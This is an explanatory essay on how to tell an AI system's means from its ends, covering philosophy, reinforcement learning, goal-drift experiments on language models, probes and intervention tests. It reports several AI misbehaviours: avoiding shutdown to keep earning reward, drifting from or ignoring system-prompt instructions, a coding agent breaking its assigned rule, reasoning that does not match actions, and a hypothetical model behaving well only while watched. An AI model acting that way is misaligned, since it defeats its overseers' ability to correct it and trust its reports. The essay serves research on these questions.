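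This theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real confusions to be messier than their formula. They think the danger is greatest where a system can rarely reach the end but can easily linger at a means. Something similar happened when researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using rewards learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned rewards were high as it climbed, and it stayed on the top rung instead of finishing the level.

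They also suggest that an AI whose user wants it to shut down might earn rewards for steps towards shutting down, and so stay on to keep taking those steps. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. But by their own account, the AI stays on to collect more rewards, so staying on is still a means. An observer who saw only that the AI avoided shutdown could easily mistake staying on for an end.

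The test is simpler for Alice. The assistant can offer her an ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables. If she takes it, she was probably eating the vegetables for her health. If she refuses, the assistant should first check whether she believes the ice cream is healthy.

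## How a means becomes an end over time

Alice may start eating vegetables only for her health and, ten years later, turn down an equally healthy ice cream because she now wants the vegetables themselves. If an assistant tested her in the first year and correctly concluded that she ate vegetables only for her health, that conclusion would now be out of date.

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought such changes were common. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want money for itself, and their desire to have it may keep growing while their desire for what it buys fades. Mill thought this happens because money helps to satisfy so many desires that people associate it with all of them, until merely having it makes them happy. He said much the same of power, fame and virtue.

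Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, and tried to reconcile this with the miser's desire for money itself by saying that money becomes part of the miser's happiness. In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore called this a glaring contradiction, because someone who wants money for itself wants something other than pleasure. An observer can usually ignore the dispute, because a miser who wants coins and a miser who wants the pleasure of owning them will both keep hoarding after the coins can no longer be spent. They would behave differently only if owning the coins stopped being pleasant.

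Mill's other explanation was habit. A person with a fixed purpose may pursue it long after it has stopped giving her any pleasure. He wrote that in such cases "we often desire it only because we will it".

### The sailor who became a banker

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, based a theory of personality on this kind of change. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. Many of his contemporaries instead traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still craves the sea. In another, a mother looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law and the neighbours, and comes to love him. She stands by him even when he turns out to be a criminal and the neighbours criticise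 her for indulging him.

Behaviourists had a simpler explanation. If an angler's fishing trips have always coincided with sun and a light wind, similar weather in the city may make him want to fish. Allport thought this left too much to chance. He also complained that a related theory, in which part of an old situation revives the whole motive, didn't explain why an aroused motive overcomes obstacles. That is the main thing to explain for anyone who defines goals by steering.

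William McDougall, who believed that all motives come from instincts, objected that if habits can become motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, yet people don't usually walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport accepted this and changed the theory, so that only unfinished skills provide their own motivation. A learner is eager to drive, but once driving is automatic, it is just a way of getting somewhere. Art and science can hold someone's interest for life because nobody ever finishes them.

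The amendment answers McDougall but can't fully explain how a means becomes an end. Many people spend forty years in jobs at which they could always improve and never grow to love them.

### Testing for the change

On the behavioural account, a means has become an end if the system used to pursue it only for some purpose and now pursues it even when it doesn't serve that purpose. To establish this, we need to test the system once early and once late, each time making the means stop serving its purpose and checking that the system has detected the change.

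| Early test | Late test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | It is still a means |
| Stops | Continues, and finds new routes if the usual one fails | The means has become an end |
| Stops | Continues, but only in the usual way | The means has become a habit |
| Continues, and finds new routes | Continues, and finds new routes | It was an end all along |

Few of Allport's examples include the early test. The sailor may have loved the sea from his first voyage, as people often love something the first time they try it. In that case he had two reasons to go to sea and later lost one, and going to sea did not change from a means into an end.

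Allport's animal examples are weaker still. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full, and others kept using a long path for a time after learning a short one. Molluscs taken from a beach kept burrowing in time with the tide for several days. Habit or an internal rhythm could explain all of this behaviour. His better evidence comes from experiments where people returned to interrupted tasks, even against considerable opposition. They were steering towards finishing the tasks, but we would need to know why they had started before calling this a change of goal.

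### Values that outlast the reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, shows how a means can stay attractive after it stops being useful. Many such systems store a *value* for each situation, an estimate of the rewards that will follow. They usually discount later rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is one step away counts as 0.9.

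Suppose a mouse learns in this way that a corridor leads to cheese worth 1. The corridor's value rises to 0.9. Then someone stops putting out the cheese. After each visit, the mouse adjusts the value:

*new value = old value + learning rate × (what followed − old value)*

"What followed" is now zero, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded visit removes a tenth of the remaining value. After ten such visits, the value is still 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.31. If the mouse never goes back, or has stopped learning, the value stays at 0.9. A mouse that worked out its route from a correct model of the maze would drop the value to zero at once.

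Earlier steps lose their value more slowly. Suppose a doorway leads to the corridor and so starts with a value of 0.81. The mouse adjusts the doorway's value using the corridor's stored value, so the doorway's value starts to fall only after the corridor's has. After ten disappointments, the doorway still has almost three-quarters of its original value (0.60), while the corridor has about a third.

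These values make sense only as predictions. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that an event's instrumental value depends on the future we expect, so adding up instrumental values can count the same good several times. The values of the doorway, the corridor and the cheese add up to 2.71, although there was only one piece of cheese, worth 1. The assistant that kept the climber on the slope made a similar mistake.

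While its values are falling, the mouse seems to have an outdated belief about cheese rather than a new goal. But suppose it has stopped learning values and still uses an accurate map to reach whichever place has the highest value. If we block the doorway, it will find another way into the empty corridor. It would then pass the late test for an end, even though nothing inside it represents the corridor as worth visiting for its own sake.

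### Sex, contraception and evolution

*Terminal Value*, a 2014 Alignment Forum wiki page, says that people value things such as friendship, curiosity and social status for their own sake because valuing them helped their ancestors pass on their genes. Sexual desire has the same kind of origin, yet the many people who use contraception still want sex, even though they know it is unlikely to lead to children.

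This differs from the case of Mill's miser, who at first wanted money for what it could buy. An early test on one of our ancestors would probably have shown that sex was already an end. Our ancestors didn't take it up as a way to spread their genes. Sex was a means only in relation to natural selection, which has no desires and favoured the desire for sex because of its effects.

The same distinction applies to trained AI systems. The CoinRun agent's training selected for a tendency to run right, which happened to earn reward. That doesn't show that the agent ever wanted the coin and later forgot why it was running.

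### Subgoals that stay on the payroll

Some people who think about AI goals compare subgoals to the staff of a growing company. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of management. The founders can close a department that stops being useful, but this may be difficult, and by then the staff may have more influence over the company than the founders do. Similarly, a subgoal can become hard to remove, and sometimes it outlives the goal it was meant to serve.

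One objection is that the founders would prevent this if they could. If a button guaranteed, with no downside, that every department would always serve the original purpose, they should press it. A sufficiently rational agent might have something like that button. If so, the tendency of means to become ends is a human weakness that better reasoning would remove.

Perhaps an agent can't use a subgoal to carry out a large task without valuing the subgoal somewhat for its own sake, just as nobody can hire people without giving them some influence over the company. This is plausible for a person, who can't work out every morning why she should brush her teeth, but less clear for a machine that can recalculate its plans with little computation. We already know how to compute a plan directly from a goal in small problems, and nobody has shown at what size this becomes impossible.

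Something can also be hard to remove without being an end. The genes for chlorophyll rarely change. A simple explanation is that they evolved early and so much else in the plant depends on them that almost any change does harm. We don't need to suppose that the rest of the plant exists to pass these genes on. Similarly, a company may keep an old computer system because so much else depends on it. To tell whether the company values the system itself, we would have to offer it a better one and pay for the move.

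### Values rearranged by reflection

The changes described so far can happen without anyone thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has described a more deliberate change, which he calls *value systematisation*, in which an agent reflects on its values and comes to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value.

For example, an editor may check facts because errors bring complaints, and choose her words carefully because confused readers cancel their subscriptions. If she notices what these practices have in common, she may start to care about accuracy in general as an end in itself. She might then correct an error that no reader would notice.

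Reflection can also turn an end into a means. A man brought up to value honesty for itself may decide that it matters only because it usually makes people better off, and start telling lies that he thinks are for the best. An observer who knew about his upbringing but not his later conclusion would trust him too much.

### Why an agent might protect its ends

According to a well-known argument, capable agents will resist such changes because they judge a proposed change to their goals by the goals they have now, and by that standard the change will usually look bad. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists "utility function preservation" and "goal content integrity" among the instrumental goals identified in a literature that it traces back to Omohundro and Bostrom.

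Suppose a woman is saving for a house, and a hypnotist offers to make her love saving for its own sake. This would raise her chance of reaching the deposit from 60% to 90%. Without hypnosis, she would certainly buy the house once she had the deposit. If she would have only a 50% chance of being willing to spend the money on it after hypnosis, her overall chance of getting the house would fall from 60% to 45%, so she should refuse. But if she would have an 80% chance of being willing to spend it, her overall chance would rise to 72%. An agent can therefore have good reason, judged by its original goal, to let a means become an end.

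The argument also covers only changes that the agent foresees and can prevent. The mother in Allport's example came to love her child without first being given a choice. Once a goal has changed, the argument implies that the agent will protect the new one. For example, a miser who is offered a cure for his love of money will judge the cure by how much money it leaves him.

An everyday objection is that means usually don't become ends. Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it's gone. He also thinks the human mind tracks means and ends in a rather makeshift way, which may explain the exceptions.

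John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that means and ends are different kinds of goal. They imagine someone who wants to bake a cake and cares about nothing else. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. When she buys cocoa, however, she takes care not to break the eggs or damage the oven, because she still needs them. Pursuing a means is therefore limited by whatever else the end requires, and it leaves more room for other goals than pursuing an end does.

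If they are right, a means that becomes an end loses the limits its original purpose gave it. Someone who wanted cocoa for its own sake would have no reason to spare the eggs. An observer can therefore also check whether the system still protects the things that the original purpose would need. But a means has only the limits that its end gives it, so a baker who wants cocoa only for baking still has no reason to protect her neighbour's oven.

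The blogger nostalgebraist questions the assumption behind much of this debate that a very intelligent system would have a fixed top-level goal. People revise what they care about as they learn, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence would stop them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that evolved agents have no single utility function and that truly intelligent AI must be just as flexible and opportunistic. The claim about people seems right, but the conclusion about AI is too strong. A chess program can adapt its play to each position while its goal of winning stays fixed. The doubt about fixed goals still weakens the goal-preservation argument, because an agent whose values are still forming has no settled standard for rejecting a change to them.

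### Goal drift in language models

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs that AI agents turn means into ends, which they call *intrinsification*. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, told each model to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. As a step towards this goal, the model first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had ten rounds to return to the original goal by buying low-emission shares and selling the others.

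They scored purchases and sales separately, comparing each run with one that had no profit phase. For example, if a model spent 80% of its budget on low-emission shares without a profit phase and 60% after one, its drift in purchases was 0.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially, and drifted more after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 rounds. Models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

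Although this looks like a means becoming an end, further tests suggest that the models were mainly copying patterns from earlier in the conversation. In one test, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the models had written in the profit phase with random strings. The models drifted more when their history contained more of these strings, and continuing a pattern of random strings does not mean that a model has come to value them. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to drift most in this one, but Arike and colleagues call the test only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

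At the end, they also asked the models what their goal was. When the simulation included messages pressing the models to pursue profit, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that didn't match its instructions. So it may have lost track of its instructions, much as the commuter may not know that her office has moved.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reversed the goals, so that cutting emissions was the temporary one. The newer models consistently identified when to switch goals, and most then drifted little, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had difficulty making the switch.

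In a harder version, GPT-4o mini managed the fund for the temporary phase and ten more rounds before a newer model took over. When the temporary phase had lasted 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten rounds. The others put each new budget into profitable shares but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions said to use the whole budget. But if holding environmental shares had become an end, we would expect the models to buy more of them. These models had also never pursued the temporary goal themselves, so it could not have changed from a means into an end for them.

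Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. In a related test without the temporary goal, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt left out the fact that the budget included shares the model already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt included this detail.

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues comes closer to showing that a model can keep pursuing a goal after it is withdrawn. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit had failed to notice the new prompt or had chosen to ignore it. Either way, the experiment doesn't show a means becoming an end, because profit was the assigned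 goal from the start.

An agent can also drift from its instructions towards values it already has. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one test, the rule was to save time by not rechecking users' logins, while comments in the code said to put security first. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Results varied between models, and in another test Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Saebo and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to models holding some values more strongly than others. The drift seems to have happened because an existing value overrode an instruction, not because a means became an end.

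The useless key may be a better candidate for a means that became an end. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B was drawn to it because the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. That would resemble Mill's account of money, with an object keeping its appeal after it has lost its use. But nobody tested the model before it formed the association, and it may instead have expected to need the key.

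None of these experiments shows a means becoming an end. The trading and coding experiments may also have been a poor test, since the models got their goals from prompts and weren't retrained. A change like the miser's might be more likely during training, when experience alters the system.

The investment fund could still provide a better test. Early in the profit phase, an experimenter would tell the model that the fund had already reached its target size and check that it stopped pursuing profit. In a separate run, the experimenter would let the phase run much longer, then ask the model to confirm that it was over. The experimenter would also block the usual way of buying profitable shares, so that the model could not simply repeat its earlier moves. If the model looked for another way to buy the shares, that would be much stronger evidence that profit had become an end.

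## Checking the attribution against the system's inner workings

If a trading model found a new way to buy profitable shares after the usual one failed, its behaviour would suggest that buying them was its goal. Researchers might then look inside the model and find no sign of that goal. Which evidence to believe depends partly on whether a goal is the behaviour itself or something that causes it, and partly on how good the internal evidence is.

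### Whether behaviour is enough

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued that a system's goal-directedness depends only on what it would do in every possible environment. People ask whether an AI is goal-directed because they want to know how safe and useful it will be, and he thought both depend on what it does. So two systems that would always act alike are equally goal-directed, even if one looks up its actions in an enormous table and the other contains a little man who thinks them through. Shimi agreed that studying a system's structure is useful, since nobody can watch it in every environment, but he thought structure only helps us work out how the system would behave.

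Richard Ngo replied by comparing goals to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether he is safe to be near, but one of two equally angry people may be less dangerous because he is tired and goes to bed. A concept can therefore help predict behaviour without being defined by it. A behavioural definition of anger would also miss things like imagining a punch. Ngo expected a behavioural definition of goals to repeat the behaviourists' mistakes, because people think and learn about goals in terms of what goes on in the mind.

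Shimi conceded that his original argument probably fails. But he still thought that if he only wanted to know whether Ngo would punch him, it would make no difference whether Ngo was really angry or would just act exactly like an angry man in every situation.

Ngo objected to that last condition, arguing that two generally intelligent systems that always act alike but think differently are so unlike anything we will meet that they shouldn't shape our concepts. Real observers see only some of what a system does, so how it thinks matters. For example, it would be hard to tell the full AlphaGo program from one of its networks playing alone, without search, just by watching their moves. But knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in new positions.

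Another participant pointed out that we also need to understand what humans want, so that AI can help them get it. It is less clear that we should define what humans want by their behaviour. The same difficulty arose with the grandmaster, whose moves were compatible with wanting to lose.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi later said he wasn't denying that systems have beliefs and desires. He also repeated that we probably need to know a system's structure to check whether it is goal-directed, because there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do. So he and Ngo would both examine a system's internals in practice, but they disagree about what makes the attribution true. This disagreement matters most for a system that doesn't think but behaves exactly like one that does.

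### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block, describes such a system. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In Block's example, a huge team would list all those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it does the same with all three lines, and so on.

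The machine would give a sensible answer to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He argues that the same method could in principle control a robot. If the robot's senses can register only a finite number of inputs in a given time, programmers could list a suitable response to every sequence of them. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as this one. He doesn't require machines to think as people do, and he accepts that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent.

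Suppose the programmers write the robot's list by imagining someone who wants tea. The robot fills the kettle, and if there is no milk, it borrows some from a neighbour. On the behavioural account, it has the goal of making tea. A defender can accept this, because the account doesn't imply that the robot thinks or understands anything. Anyone trying to keep the robot away from the kettle would face the same problem as with a person. Block's example shows that we can't infer thought from steering alone.

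Block compares his machine to Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, as white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so his brilliant play is really theirs. But a behavioural test would expose Jones. If a beginner took over from one grandmaster, Jones would start playing like a beginner against the other. He also can't win both games, because a win on one board means a loss on the other. No such test would expose the robot, because its programmers have already listed a good response to every situation that could arise in the time allowed.

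Nobody will ever build the full list of responses, so a real system that copes with so many situations must have some more compact way of producing them. Short lists are a more realistic worry, because a system that has memorised what to do in the situations we test may fail in all the others.

### What to look for inside

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an online post, calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide its workings into a goal and a process that pursues it. The goal should be a fairly compact part of the system, and the process should be able to achieve it in many environments. A car's navigation system is a clear case, since it stores the destination in one place and uses a separate program to find a route there.

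The post compares this with honesty. People are honest in the behavioural sense if they tend to tell the truth, and in the mechanistic sense if they value telling it. A swindler who is still winning a victim's trust may be honest only in the behavioural sense.

Knowing how a system works helps most in situations that nobody has tested. The post mentions that a program that solves mazes might search through possible paths or rely on rules of thumb. Suppose the rule is to follow the left-hand wall. This works in any maze where all the walls connect to the outer one, so both programs could pass a thousand tests on such mazes. But if the exit is in the middle and the walls around it stand apart from the rest, the rule leads back to the entrance. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this failure without building the maze.

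Looking inside might also reveal a goal that a system is hiding. A reader of *Redux* pointed out that a goal-directed system could behave in almost any way for a while to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system must eventually pursue its goal to achieve it. That is probably true, but an observer may need to know the goal before then.

Failing to find a representation of the goal inside the system is weaker evidence. The post leaves open whether a collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, add that different systems may pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. They also cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice learned to represent their progress through a task instead of a particular goal. A researcher who looked only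 for a representation of the cheese might therefore not find one, even in a mouse that always gets the cheese.

### A classifier for goal-directed policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to recognise goal-directed systems without first identifying their goals. They began with small decision problems and produced policies in three ways:

- They chose every action at random.
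- They assigned random rewards throughout the problem, then found a policy that earned nearly as much as possible.
- They did the same but put rewards in only a few places.

They expected the last method to produce the most goal-directed policies, because a system has to look further ahead to reach rare rewards. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of these sources. If *p* is the probability it gives that a policy came from the more goal-directed source, then

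*goal-directedness = p / (1 − p)*

For example, if *p* is 0.8, the score is 4, which means the more goal-directed source is four times as likely as the other to produce this policy.

Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to the language model Llama 2 7B. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of worked answers to maths problems, and others on a single random token from each answer, which they treated as similar to rare rewards. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart by their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per answer between the two kinds.

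It is hard to know what the classifier has learned to recognise. Xu and Rivera tested it on policies for driving a simulated taxi, each of which specified what to do in 500 situations. They changed 70 to 80 of these actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have made the policies less goal-directed, but the scores stayed roughly the same. They then swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north wherever it would have driven south, and the scores still didn't change. Xu and Rivera suspected that the classifier was measuring how often the taxi stayed where it was.

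The result for Llama has a similar weakness. The classifier detects how the researchers trained a model, but their experiments don't establish that training on fewer tokens gives a model stronger goals. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more general doubt. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) did no better than chance at telling which task the network had learned. But Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier used activity rather than weights, so this result doesn't rule out their approach.

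### Decoding a language model's map

In a February 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues looked for GPT-OSS-20B's beliefs about the grid it was navigating and the moves it planned to make. For the behavioural half of the study, they compared the model's moves with the best moves on each grid, which they found with a search algorithm. They varied the size of the grids and the number of walls, made ten grids of each kind and ran the model ten times on each grid. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All its moves were optimal on grids without walls, but only 66.6% were optimal in the densest mazes.

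A mistake might mean that the model was not trying to reach the goal square, or that it was wrong about where things were. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it started to reason. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict from this activity whether each square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing.

The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and the resulting maps were blurred. Across grid sizes, it recognised the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The probe was less reliable at identifying walls.

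They then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on these maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. If we looked only at behaviour, all these mistakes would count against the claim that the model was steering towards the goal square. The maps suggest that many of them came from false beliefs, as with the man who drank petrol.

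These results call for caution, partly because the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. On average across grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also lets more moves count as optimal. Some of the matches must also be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good.

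Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time from activity recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. But it predicted the first five moves better from the earlier activity, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The maps also became less accurate after reasoning, with the share of correct squares falling from 75% to 60%. The model's activity therefore seems to shift from representing the layout of the grid to representing the next move. A researcher who recorded the activity only after reasoning might wrongly conclude that the model barely represented where it was going.

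The two kinds of evidence mostly support each other. The model usually moves towards the goal square, and its activity contains the approximate position of that square and some information about the moves ahead. But a model told to stay away from the square would also need to know where it was, so the map probe is better evidence of the model's beliefs than of its goals. The probe also had no category for keys, so it can't explain why the model picked up useless ones.

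### Changing what is inside

A probe can find information that the system never uses. For example, we could estimate a room's temperature from the exact length of a metal curtain rail, but the rail doesn't control the heating. To find out whether a system uses a piece of information, we have to change that information and see whether the system's behavior changes.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes tests based on intervention to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information".

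A thermostat shows what testing for a stored goal might involve. If we turn its dial from 70°F to 60°F, the house cools to 60°F, and the thermostat holds it there on cold nights just as it held it at 70°F before. A small change in one place redirects all of its steering. By contrast, the programmers of Block's tea-making robot would have to rewrite an astronomical number of separate entries to make it prefer coffee. So we could use this difference to tell the robot from a system with a stored goal, even though no behavioural test could distinguish them.

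To test whether a system *stabilises* its goal, we could disturb the stored goal and see whether the system restores it. The thermostat fails this test because its dial stays wherever we leave it. On the behavioural account, the thermostat still has a goal, but we can easily give it another one.

If a goal has several parts, we can try changing just one of them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. In another situation, it wants the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. If we could replace blue with pink in the rat's stored goal, it should still go to the yellow cheese but visit the pink one instead of the blue. If it wandered at random, we would probably have damaged something rather than changed its goal.

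Arghal and colleagues did some preliminary experiments to see whether changing GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity would change its moves. They replaced parts of that activity with activity from versions of the grid in which the model or the goal square was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read it, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as showing it another grid, so this doesn't tell us where the model stores its goal. Arghal and colleagues say that they have not yet established a causal link between what the probes read and what the model does.

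### Stated reasons as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers often use this text to work out a model's goals. In August 2026, for example, METR examined both the actions and the written reasoning of a group of OpenAI's agents and inferred a motive for their behaviour.

Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but it may not match what the model does. As we saw, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again and then didn't. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that reading these records by hand is slow and highly subjective. We can make it less subjective by deciding in advance what would count as evidence for each candidate goal and having several people read the text separately.

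Stated reasons may be most useful for suggesting goals to test, including some that no observer had considered. Suppose GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it was fetching the key in case it met a locked door. If we then told it that there were no doors and it left the key alone, we would have some reason to believe its explanation. If it fetched the key anyway and gave a new reason, we should suspect that it would have fetched the key whatever it wrote.

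We can also change the reasoning. If the model writes that the goal is on the left, we could replace "left" with "right" before it chooses a move. If it then goes right, its move depends on the text. If it still goes left, it must be relying on something else, such as the grid. GPT-OSS-20B's next move was easier to decode after it had reasoned, which suggests that the reasoning helps it choose, but not that it chooses for the reasons it gives.

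A model's stated reasons are least trustworthy when it would benefit from misleading its readers. A model trying to avoid being switched off might behave well and say that it only wants to help, so its explanation would add little to the evidence from its behaviour. If it wrote instead that it was behaving well only until nobody was watching, that would be much stronger evidence, because a model hiding its goal would have good reason to leave this out. Even then, it might be imitating a story from its training data, so we would need to see what it does when it believes nobody is watching.
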